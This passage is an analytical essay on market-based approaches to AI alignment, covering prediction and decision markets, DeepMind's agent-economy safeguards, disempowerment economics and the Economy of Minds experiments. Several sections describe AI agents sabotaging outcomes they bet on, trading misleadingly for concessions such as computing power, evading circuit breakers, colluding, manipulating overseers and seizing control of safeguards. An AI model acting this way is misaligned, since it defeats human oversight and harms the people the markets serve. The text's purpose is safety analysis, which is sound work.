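A contract on nominal GDP is possible because statisticians publish a figure for it, but no agency publishes one for alignment. Lyons and colleagues don't specify what their contract would pay on, and suggest only that people might split the question into many smaller ones about the outcomes they want. A contract could, for example, pay according to the number of harmful incidents that companies report. But traders who bet on a low number could profit from hiding incidents as well as from preventing them.

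The economist Robin Hanson, in *Futarchy*, assigns this part of the problem to politics. Futarchy is a form of government in which citizens would "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define national welfare and oversee its measurement, perhaps starting from GDP and adding leisure, health and the environment. A proposal would become law when prices in a betting market clearly indicated that it would raise this measure. Hanson points out that betting markets have often beaten other forecasts, including opinion polls on American elections and Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. But this record concerns outcomes that people could later check without much dispute. An alignment contract would need someone, such as elected representatives, to decide what to measure, and a judge whom the traders could not bribe, deceive or threaten.

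Some traders could also bring about the outcome they had bet on. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer who bets on a vote. The staffer knows more than the public about how the vote will go and can also influence it. AI systems trading on their own behaviour would be in a similar position. If a contract paying $1 in the event of an AI incident cost 5 cents, an agent could buy 1,000 contracts for $50, cause an incident and make a $950 profit.

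A sponsor can design payments that remove the incentive for such sabotage, but this may be expensive. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) describes a 2009 result that a sponsor with n forecasters may have to pay up to n times as much as it would if they could not influence the outcome. With a thousand AI traders, the sponsor could have to pay up to a thousand times as much.

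An AI system might also care more about how people respond to its trades than about its trading profits. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies forecasters who have their own stake in a decision. In the alignment compiler, every trade would prompt people to change something, so an agent could use trades to obtain concessions. If it valued extra computing power at $1 million, it would accept a $1,000 loss on misleading trades to get it.

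### Rewarding honest forecasts

Ordinary prediction markets can reward honesty when traders care only about their winnings and cannot affect the outcome. They use a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting what they believe. These rules may fail when people use the forecasts to choose between actions, because nobody finds out what the rejected action would have done.

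Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two policies a market forecasts is more likely to succeed. The market gives policy A a 30 percent chance of success and policy B a 70 percent chance. A trader knows that A's chance is 60 percent and that the forecast for B is correct. The market uses a proper scoring rule, paying traders $100 multiplied by the reduction they make in a forecast's squared error. If the government adopted A, raising the forecast for A to 60 percent would earn the trader $9 on average.

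An honest trader earns nothing, however, because B still has the better forecast, so the government adopts B and cancels all bets on A. The trader does better by also pushing B's forecast down to 55 percent. The government then adopts A, the worse policy, and pays the trader $9 on average. It cancels the false bet on B, so that bet costs the trader nothing. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied this problem in 2010. As *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarises their result, even a fully informed trader with no preference between the options may gain by getting a worse one chosen.

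*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) explains a solution by Yiling Chen and colleagues. The decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides each payment by the chance the chosen option had. In the example, the government might give the policy with the better forecast a 90 percent chance of being adopted and the other a 10 percent chance.

| What the trader does | Average gain on A | Average gain on B | Total |
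|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects A and leaves B alone | $9 | $0 | $9 |
| Corrects A and lowers B to 55 percent | $9 | −$2.25 | $6.75 |

The honest trader now has only a one-in-ten chance that the government will adopt A, but the payment would be ten times as large. A false forecast for B also has an expected cost, because the government might adopt B. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Chen and colleagues proved that this kind of random choice is both necessary and sufficient for honesty. Wang and Pfeiffer showed how to run such a market through ordinary trading, with each winning contract paying $1 divided by the chance that the chosen option had of being chosen.

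The drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes choose an option with a worse market forecast. Making such choices rarer increases the payments. As *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, small probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose the decision maker to large losses in the worst case. An option with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen would require payments a thousand times the usual size.

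For AI, the random choice itself could be dangerous. A regulator using this method to decide whether a company may release a powerful AI system would occasionally have to allow the release even when the market forecast a disaster. The regulator could leave unacceptable options off the list, but would have to identify them without using the market.

Randomness can also help when traders think a decision will reveal hidden information. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* describes a hypothetical case in which the chair of Tesla's board uses two markets to decide whether to fire Elon Musk. One forecasts the share price if Musk goes and the other the price if he stays. Suppose firing him would always add $20 to the share price, but traders believe the board will fire him only if it discovers a serious problem. With the problem, the shares would be worth $180 if he stayed and $200 if he left. Without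 it, they would be worth $300 if he stayed. The markets would then forecast $200 if the board fires him and $300 if it doesn't, so firing him would seem to lower the share price by $100 when it would actually raise it by $20.

Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, recommends letting people with inside information trade and announcing the time of the decision only shortly before it is made, so that traders have less reason to expect the decision to reveal anything new. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes the market would otherwise have approved. Rejecting good options at random suits AI safety better than approving bad ones at random, because it would usually just delay something useful. But it guarantees good forecasts only for what happens without a change, so forecasts for adopting one could still be biased. It also does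 not meet Chen and colleagues' condition, since a change the market opposes would have no chance of adoption.

A published forecast can also change the outcome directly. Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scoring rules can then reward experts for manipulating events, and constructed a class of rules that avoid this in a simple model. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) found that the distortion is small when every trader has little influence on the overall forecast, but that the forecast may be wrong when some traders have a lot. An alignment market in which one company's AI systems did most of the trading would be especially vulnerable to this distortion.

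### Separate economies for AI agents

The DeepMind proposals begin with the boundary between the AI agents' market and the human economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. They expect a vast one to emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy. They warn that a crisis among AI agents could spread in the same way as the flash crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse that automated trading appears to have caused.

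A designed economy could have stronger barriers. For example, agents might use their own currency, and regulators could control its exchange for ordinary money. But the barriers could not be complete, because an agent economy that never affected the outside world would be useless.

In one of the paper's examples, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One user cares most about being near the beach, while the other wants good public transport. The assistants bid against each other, so no outsider has to judge which user deserves the accommodation. The assistant that gives way receives compensation in the agents' currency, which it can spend on something its user cares about more.

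Such bidding would favour the rich if agents could spend whatever their users could afford. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest giving each user the same amount of currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing power, data and priority for urgent tasks. They take this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an "envy test", which a division passes if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Equal budgets can pass this test because everyone faces the same prices, so anyone who wanted another user's purchases could have bought them instead.

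This reasoning assumes that agents choose well for their users and that prices balance supply and demand. If two users would each spend their whole budget on the only available room, the loser of the auction may envy the winner. Being able to spend the money later would help, and the paper cites early work in which such auctions gave good results when agents planned ahead. Unequal ability is a more persistent problem, because more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users in preliminary studies. Equal budgets would therefore not guarantee equal bargaining power. People without an agent would not be represented in the auction.

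Equal budgets also require a reliable way to count people. Someone who could register a hundred false identities would receive a hundred budgets. Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person. One existing system does this through a network of people who vouch for each other, and another scans the iris. Agents would also carry signed digital credentials, such as a record of completed sales, which buyers could check before dealing with them for the first time.

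### Several layers of protection

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a later paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), applies these ideas to a more serious danger. A network of limited agents might combine their skills to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task people routinely do, perhaps without anyone noticing. Most safety methods assume instead that AGI will arrive as a single system, which its developer can test before release. The paper calls the network "patchwork AGI" and suggests that it could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers could regulate the visible transactions between agents instead of trying to align one opaque system.

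DeepMind's proposed protection has four layers: market design, safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. The standards require every agent to be individually aligned before it can enter the market. Lyons and colleagues, by contrast, think an individual agent cannot be aligned or misaligned by itself. DeepMind's approach is more cautious because it doesn't rely on incentives alone to restrain an agent with harmful goals.

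Several layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If four layers each missed one attack in ten independently, only one in 10,000 would get through, but if all four missed the same attacks, one in ten would. The paper notes that agents may be copies of a single model. If the automated overseers used that model too, they might miss the same attacks.

The market layer includes charges for externalities. In the paper's example, agents share a database, and one of them fills it with repetitive text, which makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. An automatic fee would be higher for material more similar to what the database already holds, so an agent would pay a lot to add text that was 95 percent redundant and little to add something new and verifiable. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that repetition is sometimes useful, so the fee would need a better measure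 of what information is worth for each kind of problem. An agent might also avoid the fee by rewording old material until it looked new.

Rewarding safety is difficult for a similar reason. Careful agents may be slower and more expensive than careless ones, so customers who can't tell the difference will choose the careless ones. Safety certificates could let careful agents charge more, but the paper acknowledges that the risks of a complex task can't always be estimated in advance.

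For high-stakes tasks, an agent would first deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an agent could gain $100 by cheating and the overseer caught one cheat in five. If the agent kept the $100 either way, the bond would have to exceed $500 to deter it. Large bonds would also exclude honest newcomers with little money, and no bond could cover a catastrophe. An agent caught cheating would also lose its reputation and its access to the market. This would deter cheating only if the agent couldn't return under another name, so each agent would need a permanent identity tied to a legally verified owner.

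Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading in response to warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group of agents acquiring most of the computing power. The first step might be to raise transaction costs for a few fast-moving agents, and the last would be to pause all non-essential activity. Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to learn to stay just below any fixed limit, so they want overseers to vary the limits and keep them secret. They also want systems that detect signs of collusion.

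People could not check every transaction at this speed. Under Tomašev and colleagues' plan, AI overseers would watch the market and pass suspicious cases to automated judges, which could freeze accounts while they gathered evidence. Human experts would handle only the hardest or most serious cases. The later paper warns that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate these experts. The AI judges would also need protection against manipulation.

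Somebody would also have to control the identity register, the circuit breakers and the power to freeze accounts. Tomašev and colleagues call the possible takeover of these controls a critical vulnerability. A company, a government or the agents themselves could take them over and disable the safeguards or turn them against others. Spreading control among several bodies would reduce this risk but could make it harder to stop a fast-moving crisis.

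The paper describes many of its measures as not yet fully developed in practice. Tomašev and colleagues had already recommended supervised trials of limited tasks, such as managing a university's energy grid, a city's delivery vehicles or the water supply of a farming district. Meters can measure energy and water, and an operator could suspend such a market if it went wrong. These trials would therefore fairly test the auctions and circuit breakers, but they would test the charges for harm under much easier conditions than an open economy.

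## The case against: compatible plans are not a shared goal

In equilibrium, everyone can carry out their plans, but some of those plans may be pointless or harmful, and people with more money can carry out bigger ones. The agent markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose would need bonds, overseers and outside regulation as well as prices, which a sceptic could take as a sign that prices contribute less to coordination than Lyons and Levin believe.

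### Whose wants count

Suppose two AI agents are the only buyers of 100 units of computing and have nothing else to spend money on. One has a budget of 90 and the other a budget of 10. Each spends everything, so the price is 1 per unit and they get 90 and 10 units. Then the poorer agent gets an urgent task, such as finding out why a hospital's generator is failing. It still has only 10 to spend, so neither the price nor the shares change.

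Suppose each extra unit is now worth 1 to the richer agent and 5 to the poorer one. Moving 30 units to the poorer agent would raise total value by 120, but that agent can't pay for them. The richer agent would lose by giving them away, so the original split is still Pareto efficient. The robot's three programs reached the highest total value only because each could pay whatever a unit was worth to it, and because their designer had measured all their benefits on one scale.

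Markets do take some account of need. In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, the economist Weitzman (1974) compared a market with a scheme that gives everyone the same ration of a scarce good. People buy more of the good either because they need it more or because they have more money, and the model assumes that need and income vary independently. The market is better at getting the good to those who need it most if differences in need account for more than half of the variance in what people buy. Suppose that variance is 10 across the whole population. If it is 7 among people with the same income, whose purchases differ only because of need, the market does better. If it is 3, equal rations do better. The model ignores what happens to the money buyers pay, which Weitzman warned might matter most of all.

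In the Thoughtforms Life discussion, Bloomin distinguishes aligning people's actions, so that they don't get in each other's way, from aligning their beliefs about the world and aligning their values. Bloomin thinks economics mainly deals with actions, although prices also spread knowledge and let people with different values trade. But each kind of alignment affects the others. People who want different things ask different questions about the world, so they learn different things, and people with different beliefs may not agree on what to do. The two agents have aligned their actions perfectly, since they never claim the same unit of computing, but the price gives neither of them a reason to care about the other's task.

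Lyons replied that trade works without such agreement, since a shoe seller need not understand why anyone wants the shoes. But he was unsure when differences in values need attention and when they can safely be left alone. Shoes are an easy case because the sale hardly affects anyone else. If the buyer wanted explosives, a seller who cared only about the price would endanger other people.

A better reply is that whoever builds a system of AI agents can choose their budgets and rewards. In the example, equal budgets would help if the agents could also buy something else, such as storage. With a budget of 50 each, the agent with the urgent task might spend 40 on computing and the other agent might spend 10, so the price would be 0.5 and they would get 80 and 20 units. If they could buy only computing, each would get 50 units however urgent its task.

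The designer could also make agents share rewards, which Bloomin compares to the way relatives care for each other. If the richer agent received more than a fifth of any benefit to the poorer one, it would gain by giving up a unit worth 1 to itself and 5 to the other. Bloomin points out that agents trained this way learn to help whoever carries a certain marker, and that somebody could change the marker after training. An agent that copied the marker could get help it was not meant to have.

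Both methods can work, but the common aim then comes from the designer, not the prices. The designer also has to know roughly what the tasks are worth. A designer can easily log in to check on two agents, but with thousands of them would face Hayek's problem again.

### Preventing theft

People generally won't pay for something they can take more cheaply. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* gives this little attention, but *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) points out that Hayek's price mechanism presupposes institutions, including competition and property rights.

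Suppose the robot's vision program finds a way to take computing capacity without paying for it, at a cost to itself of 1 per unit. It takes capacity until a further unit is worth only 1, which gives it 9 of the 12 units. Planning and speech compete for the other 3, which pushes the price up from 4 to 5.5. Planning gets 2.5 units and speech gets 0.5. The total value falls from 76 to 69.25, or to 60.25 after subtracting what vision spent on taking the capacity. An equal split without any market would have produced 72.

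The price of 5.5 correctly reflects that capacity has become scarcer, and planning and speech cut back in response. Vision has no reason to. Adjusting the price would not solve the problem, because vision would buy capacity rather than steal it only at a price below 1, and at that price the three programs would request more than 21 units. The same applies if vision gets the capacity by lying about what it needs. Something other than the price has to deter theft and fraud.

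This matters most if some agents are much more capable than others. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider a future in which people and autonomous AI systems run separate economies, each building up its own capital. That arrangement lasts only as long as the AI systems respect human property. Both economies would need the same energy, land and minerals, and sufficiently capable AI systems might take them. Anyone who argues that trade will keep such systems peaceful is therefore already assuming much of what they need to show, which is that the systems will respect human property.

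Defenders of markets can answer that people have always faced this problem. Theft is often easier than work, and societies respond with locks, courts and police. Lyons accepts that any collective intelligence has to protect its parts from one another. In the discussion with Bloomin, he gives the example of an inventor who pays for research but makes no profit because rivals copy the new technology at once. Governments grant patents to prevent this.

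*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an institution of this kind for AI agents. Entities called "A-corps" would give the agents a legal identity, so that a court could work out which one to hold liable. Protection can be even stricter inside a single computer than among people, because the programmer can build secure ownership into the rules, as Baum and Durdanovic did.

These institutions work only if they are stronger than the agents they restrain. A police force can arrest a burglar because one person is weak compared with the rest of society, but a highly capable AI system with many copies may not be. The enforcers must also care about something other than money, or a thief could outbid the victim for the verdict.

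### When people have little left to sell

A market with perfectly secure property could still stop serving most people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies satisfy human wants largely because they need human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. Shops stock coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because they work. If AI systems did the work instead, that money would by default no longer go to them.

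Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for scarce resources such as land and energy.

One case can lead to the other without any theft. Suppose a country has 100 plots of land. People have 90 to spend on land and AI-run companies have 10, so each plot costs 1 and people get 90 plots. If the companies' budget grows to 8,910 and people's stays at 90, the price rises to 90 and people get one plot. They have almost nowhere to live, even though they may be able to buy far more of whatever machines produce cheaply.

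*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) uses an economic model to show how labour could lose its importance in a market that works well. In the model, AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. Workers then earn at most what it would cost to do their work by computer. If that takes 100 units of computing at $1 each, nobody will pay a worker more than $100 for it. Wages stay positive and average higher than before such AI existed, but they stop rising with the economy.

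If everyone's work together is worth 100 units of computing and the economy has 100 units of computing, labour earns half of all income. When computing grows to 9,900 units, labour's share falls to 1 percent. Both outcomes are competitive equilibria that maximise output, so the market has not failed in the economists' usual sense. But output in Restrepo's model comes only from labour and computing. The model leaves out land, which is in fixed supply and could become unaffordable, so its favourable result for wages doesn't rule out absolute disempowerment.

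The obvious reply is to give people income from something other than work. In the land example, if people received half of the companies' 8,910, they would have 4,545 to spend and could buy about 50 plots. Growiec and colleagues compare many ways of doing this and favour two: a basic income funded by taxes on capital, and universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to a share of the income from capital, including computers and robots. Capital is now very unevenly spread. On the Gini scale, where 0 means complete equality and 1 means that one person has everything, the American figures are 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of public shares.

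Universal basic capital has the advantage that payments rise automatically as the capital stock grows. Under a basic income, capital owners would have a reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. But Growiec and colleagues note that basic capital must be kept off the market, because ownership would become concentrated again if people could sell or accumulate it.

Redistribution that leaves everybody better off is even harder. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which human labour produces AI. It finds that such redistribution requires taxing both profits and the workers who produce AI, and that the right combination of taxes changes as AI becomes more productive.

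Kulveit and colleagues expect redistribution to move the problem from the economy to the state. Governments that depend on taxes from workers have a reason to keep those workers educated, productive and reasonably content. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income would be in a similar position, with added economic power over the people it paid. If AI systems ran its police and army, it would also not need soldiers, who might refuse orders.

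In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, each loss of influence leads to further losses. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such accounts leave out how people would react, since societies notice what is happening to them and could slow or reverse the losses through conflict and organised resistance. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. But strikes lose much of their force when employers no longer need the strikers, so the resistance would have to come mainly through politics. *How to Count AIs* likewise recommends redistribution for people who lose their jobs and political safeguards against other kinds of disempowerment. Critics and defenders largely agree that prices alone would not protect people.

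### Firms and orders

Markets also contain many organisations that coordinate people without prices. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) observed that workers usually change departments because a manager tells them to, not for better pay. He borrowed a description of firms as "islands of conscious power" in an ocean of unconscious cooperation.

Coase explained firms as a way to save on the cost of using prices, an explanation Miller and Drexler later applied to software. In a market, somebody has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A buyer signing a long-term contract may not yet know exactly what work will be needed. An employment contract avoids much of this trouble because the worker agrees to follow orders within limits in return for pay, and the employer decides the details later.

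Managing people has costs too, and they rise as a firm grows, because managers make more mistakes about how to use resources. Coase concluded that a firm expands until managing one more transaction costs as much as making it on the market. Suppose each market transaction costs $5 to arrange, while a firm can manage its first transaction for 10 cents, its second for 20 cents and so on. The firm will manage 50 transactions itself and buy everything else. The boundary between firm and market can fall in unexpected places. In Coase's day, a weaver in the Lancashire cotton industry could rent power and space in a workshop and get looms and yarn on credit without joining a firm.

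Managers could run a firm as a small market, with each department buying from the others, but they rarely do. Weitzman remarked in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that inside firms the price system "does not itself pass the market test", and reported that Ford and General Motors tried it on a limited scale in the 1960s and then went back to planning.

Firms are a serious difficulty for Lyons and Levin's claim that the parts of every collective mind must coordinate through something like prices. A car company solves problems that none of its employees could solve alone, and its managers coordinate much of that work by giving orders. Lyons and Levin could answer that the company buys its steel and sells its cars at market prices, from which its managers learn what is scarce. That is true, and Coase said much the same. But it supports only the weaker claim that a collective needs information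 about scarcity from somewhere.

### When a quota beats a price

Weitzman also worked out when a planner should set a price and when it should order a fixed quantity. Suppose a planner wants about 10 crates of ball bearings. The tenth crate is expected to cost $10 to make, and each crate costs $1 more than the one before. Actual costs may be $2 per crate higher or lower, and only the producer will find out which. If the planner orders 10 crates, it gets 10. If it offers $10 per crate instead, the producer makes 8 when costs are high and 12 when they are low.

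The average advantage of the price over the quota is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

Here σ² is the variance of the planner's error about costs, which is 4 in the example. C″ is how much the cost of one more crate rises with each crate, which is 1. B″ is how much the benefit of one more crate changes with each crate, and it is negative because each crate is less useful than the last.

| Good | B″ | Saving from flexible output | Loss from missing the target | Advantage of the price |
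|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball bearings | −4 | $2 | $8 | −$6 |
| Grain | −0.5 | $2 | $1 | $1 |

Setting a price saves money for both grain and ball bearings, because the producer makes less when costs are high and more when they are low. For grain, that saving outweighs the harm of having slightly too much or too little. But a shortage of ball bearings can leave whole assembly lines idle, while surplus ones just sit in a warehouse. Weitzman's most extreme example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to provide them would waste some money, but offering a price and getting too few planes would be a disaster.

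Prices do better when there are many producers, because the producers' errors partly cancel out. Suppose several smaller producers made the ball bearings with the same total capacity, and each had its own independent surprises about costs. With four producers, the price and the quota would do equally well, and with eight the price would do better by $1. But producers with the same technology tend to have the same surprises, and then they behave like one large producer. AI agents that are copies of a single model could easily do the same.

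The formula applies to a planner who sets a price or a quota and cannot change it for a while. Weitzman acknowledged that the choice between them would not matter in this way if the planner could keep adjusting and producers responded immediately. The formula is therefore a better guide to the fees that regulators might charge AI agents for doing harm than to prices that buyers and sellers set themselves. A regulator should prefer a limit to a fee when a small increase in an activity could be catastrophic. Several regulators could follow the same rule, since Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that it still holds when different governments control pollution that crosses their borders, as long as their uncertainties are independent.

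### Whether computers could replace prices

If firms can plan, perhaps whole economies can too. The socialist calculation debate, which began in the 1920s, was about whether a planned economy could use resources sensibly without market prices. Bylund (2014) traces Coase's theory of the firm to this debate and suggests one could read the theory as a defence of planning.

Computers have revived the argument. New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* describes a common argument on the left, that Amazon and Walmart already plan on a huge scale, so socialists should be able to as well. It also discusses a book by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Thomas Ramge, who want to keep markets but rely less on prices. They complain that a price reduces everything people care about to one number. A program could instead learn from someone's reviews that they like ceramic frying pans and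 worry about carbon emissions, then find a suitable pan and negotiate for it.

Detailed data of this kind can improve the match between buyers and products, but it doesn't settle who should get the pan if there are too few, and the program in the example still haggles over the price. Amazon and Walmart are also weaker evidence for planning than they seem, because they buy and sell at prices that form outside the company. A planner of the whole economy would have no outside prices to consult.

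In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI could weaken Hayek's objection to central planning because it can record know-how that used to exist only in the heads of people on the spot and process far more information in one place. Headquarters could then make decisions that it now has to leave to local managers. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. They also discuss conditions that would still favour decentralisation.

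Acemoglu is more doubtful about planning but no more reassuring about markets. In *Would AI-enabled communism work*, a 2023 commentary in Khaleej Times, he notes that on Hayek's view even an extremely powerful language model could not handle knowledge that "cannot enter into statistics". But he asks whether markets will keep using knowledge in a decentralised way when the leading AI systems are controlled by a few large companies whose business is to centralise information.

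More computing power also makes the planner's task harder in one respect. Caton (2025), in *Hayek and the Machines*, cites Hayek's point that a sufficiently complex system has great difficulty modelling itself. A planning computer would have to predict an economy full of other AI systems, some perhaps as capable as the planner. Faster machines also give only limited help with the exponentially hard problems that both planners and markets can fail to solve. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) argues that an ideal allocation is irrelevant in practice if it takes exponentially long to find.

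A company that runs its own AI agents has a much easier job than a national planner. It can read their records, copy what one has learned to the others and choose their goals, so it may have little need for prices among them. It still has difficulty with facts that no agent has discovered yet, which Hayek thought competition was especially good at finding. Simulations have not yet tested this properly. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares several ways of organising an economy, but acknowledges that its experiment does not yet give them all the same discovery problem.

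## Does the market do the work inside an AI system?

Zhenting Qi and colleagues, mostly at Harvard and MIT, built an economy like Baum's Hayek machine out of language models and described it in *Economy of Minds*, published in June 2026. They switched off its parts one at a time, so their results help show whether the market itself improves the system.

### A market made of prompts

All the agents run on one language model, whose weights never change. They differ in their money, their bids and their prompts, which are the written instructions the model receives. One prompt describes when the agent should wake up, and another describes what it should do. Each step of a task works like this:

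1. The model applies every agent's wake-up prompt to the current state of the task.
2. Of the agents that wake up, the one with the highest bid acts.
3. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, as in the bucket brigade, and keeps any reward it earns.

Every agent also pays rent at intervals, and the program deletes any agent that has run out of money. The model then writes prompts for new agents, either by varying a rich agent's prompts or by amending a bankrupt agent's prompts to correct its mistakes.

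Baum's agents calculated a new bid for every position. Here an agent gets one fixed bid when it enters, slightly above the highest bid among the agents it first competes with. Every newcomer is therefore sure to win once, which tests what it can do, but it can't raise its bid if its work turns out to be worth more.

Suppose an agent does work worth 10 but bids 6. A newcomer whose work is worth 8 then bids 6.1. The newcomer wins whenever both wake up and makes a profit of 1.9 each time, while the better agent sits idle, pays rent and may go bankrupt. Later newcomers push the top bid higher, and once it passes 8, only agents whose work is worth more than 8 can make a profit. Qi and colleagues prove that the top surviving bid in a recurring situation ends up close to the value of the best available agent, provided that payoffs stay stable and good newcomers keep arriving. This can be slow. If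 each newcomer raises the top bid by 0.1, getting from 6 to 8 takes 20 newcomers, and the finance economy trained on only 30 tasks.

A fixed bid also cannot reflect how a task is going. An agent's next move might be worth 9 when the answer is close and 1 when the group has gone badly wrong, and no single bid matches both. But the paper's proof that the auction approaches the performance of an ideal coordinator assumes that each bid gets close to the value of the agent's move in every situation. In practice the system has to rely mostly on the wake-up prompts to match agents to situations. During tests the program also switches off payments, and the auction becomes a fixed order of priority among the agents that wake up.

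### Results on five tasks

Qi and colleagues gave each agent only part of what a task needs. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, planners, executors and verifiers could each write only 64 to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. On a benchmark of questions about company filings, each agent had only one of four tools. They mainly compared these agents with a single agent that had no such limits.

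| Task | Economy's headline result | Economy's mean | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% (15.9% before training) | 43.9% | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
| MATH, Gemma 2 9B | 45.1% (4.2% before training) | Not given | 44.3% for one unrestricted agent |
| Finance | 60.0% (45.0% before training) | 52.5% | 45.0% for one unrestricted agent, 50.0% for a group that debates |
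| Scientific research | 20.0% | 8.5% | 5.0% best and 1.8% mean for self-improving agents without a market |
| Chip design (energy used × time taken, lower is better) | 39.3 | Not given | 43.1 for one unrestricted agent, 80.2 for a specialised program |
| Cloudcast (cost of copying data between cloud regions) | $657 | $673 | $930 for an evolutionary coding agent |

The headline figure for Llama comes from the best run. The mean across runs is eight points below the unrestricted agent's score of 51.9, which was taken from published results and not measured again. Training on the hardest problems first instead of the easiest lowered the final score from about 57 to about 47, a larger difference than the claimed advantage over a single agent. Both models tested on MATH are small and date from 2024, so prompts that make up for their weaknesses may do little for a stronger model.

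The finance and science tests had only 20 questions each. The economy beat the debating group by two questions in finance, and its best science score was four correct answers against one. In chip design, the single agent achieved about nine tenths of the economy's improvement over the specialised program. The economy's further gain of 9 percent is real but small compared with the language model's contribution.

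The economy's clearest win is on Cloudcast, although the paper describes $673 as the average cost of three attempts in one place and as the best cost in another. The *Economy of Minds* project page confirms that $673 is the average and $657 the best. A group that made repeated attempts without any selection only got the cost down to $999. But each of the economy's attempts began with the program left by the previous one, so some of the gap may come from building on earlier work.

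The comparisons also did not hold the amount of computation equal. On Cloudcast, the economy had 30 episodes and the coding agent had 300 iterations, but a single episode could include more than 20 actions. Every possible action also requires a round of wake-up checks. One science question took three actions in a society of 14 agents, which could mean about 40 checks in addition to the actions.

### What happened without the auction

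The most useful evidence comes from the finance benchmark, where the researchers removed one part of the economy at a time.

| Version | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| No auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| No new agents based on bankrupt ones | 26.0 | 40.0 |
| No new agents based on rich ones | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| One unrestricted agent | 45.0 | 45.0 |

Without the auction, the mean score fell by 4.5 points, which is less than one question on a 20-question test. Chance alone typically moves a score near 50 percent by about 11 points on a test of that length. The mean without the auction was still above the single agent's 45.0.

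Removing the agents that learn from bankruptcies lowered the economy's score by 26.5 points, or more than five questions, to far below the 45.0 that the starting agents scored before any training. Bidding, paying and going bankrupt therefore seem to have done more harm than good unless the model also rewrote the failures.

The Harvard institute that hosts the project draws a more favourable conclusion. In *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, John (2026) takes the drop in performance as a sign that the system's organisation, and not just the number of agents, contributed to the gains. The table supports this for the economy as a whole, but gives little evidence that the auction contributed.

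Prices could still matter more than the table suggests, because payments determine which agents become rich or bankrupt, and therefore which prompts the model rewrites. On MATH, Qi and colleagues varied rent and rewards but never removed the auction. Cutting rewards to a fifth, quadrupling them or raising rent tenfold each lowered the mean from 43.9 to between 39.0 and 41.8, so performance did not depend very closely on the amounts.

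In the science run, descendants of one executor agent carried nine of the 11 successful episodes. The executor's first prompt contained general advice about showing the algebra and tracking units. Five rounds of rewriting added instructions to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns and to substitute the answer back into the original equations. An early success took ten actions, with three visits from a verifier. A later one took three actions and no verifier, because the executor now did the checking. The auction rules were the same in both, so the rewritten prompt must account for much of the change.

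In another test, the researchers added a finance agent with all four tools to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single copy while the specialists spread. The researchers attribute this to the specialists' sharper prompts. Another possible explanation is the entry rule, under which any new specialist outbids an older generalist at their first meeting, however good the generalist is.

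Selection may be valuable in its own right. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that markets and evolution are poor at short-run planning but respond to real results, so they can correct faster methods that have gone wrong. On this view, a firm's managers plan, and bankruptcy is the check on their plans. *Economy of Minds* fits that description well, with the language model as the planner. Its success would then be due to competition rather than to prices as Hayek described them.

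### Coordination with and without a centre

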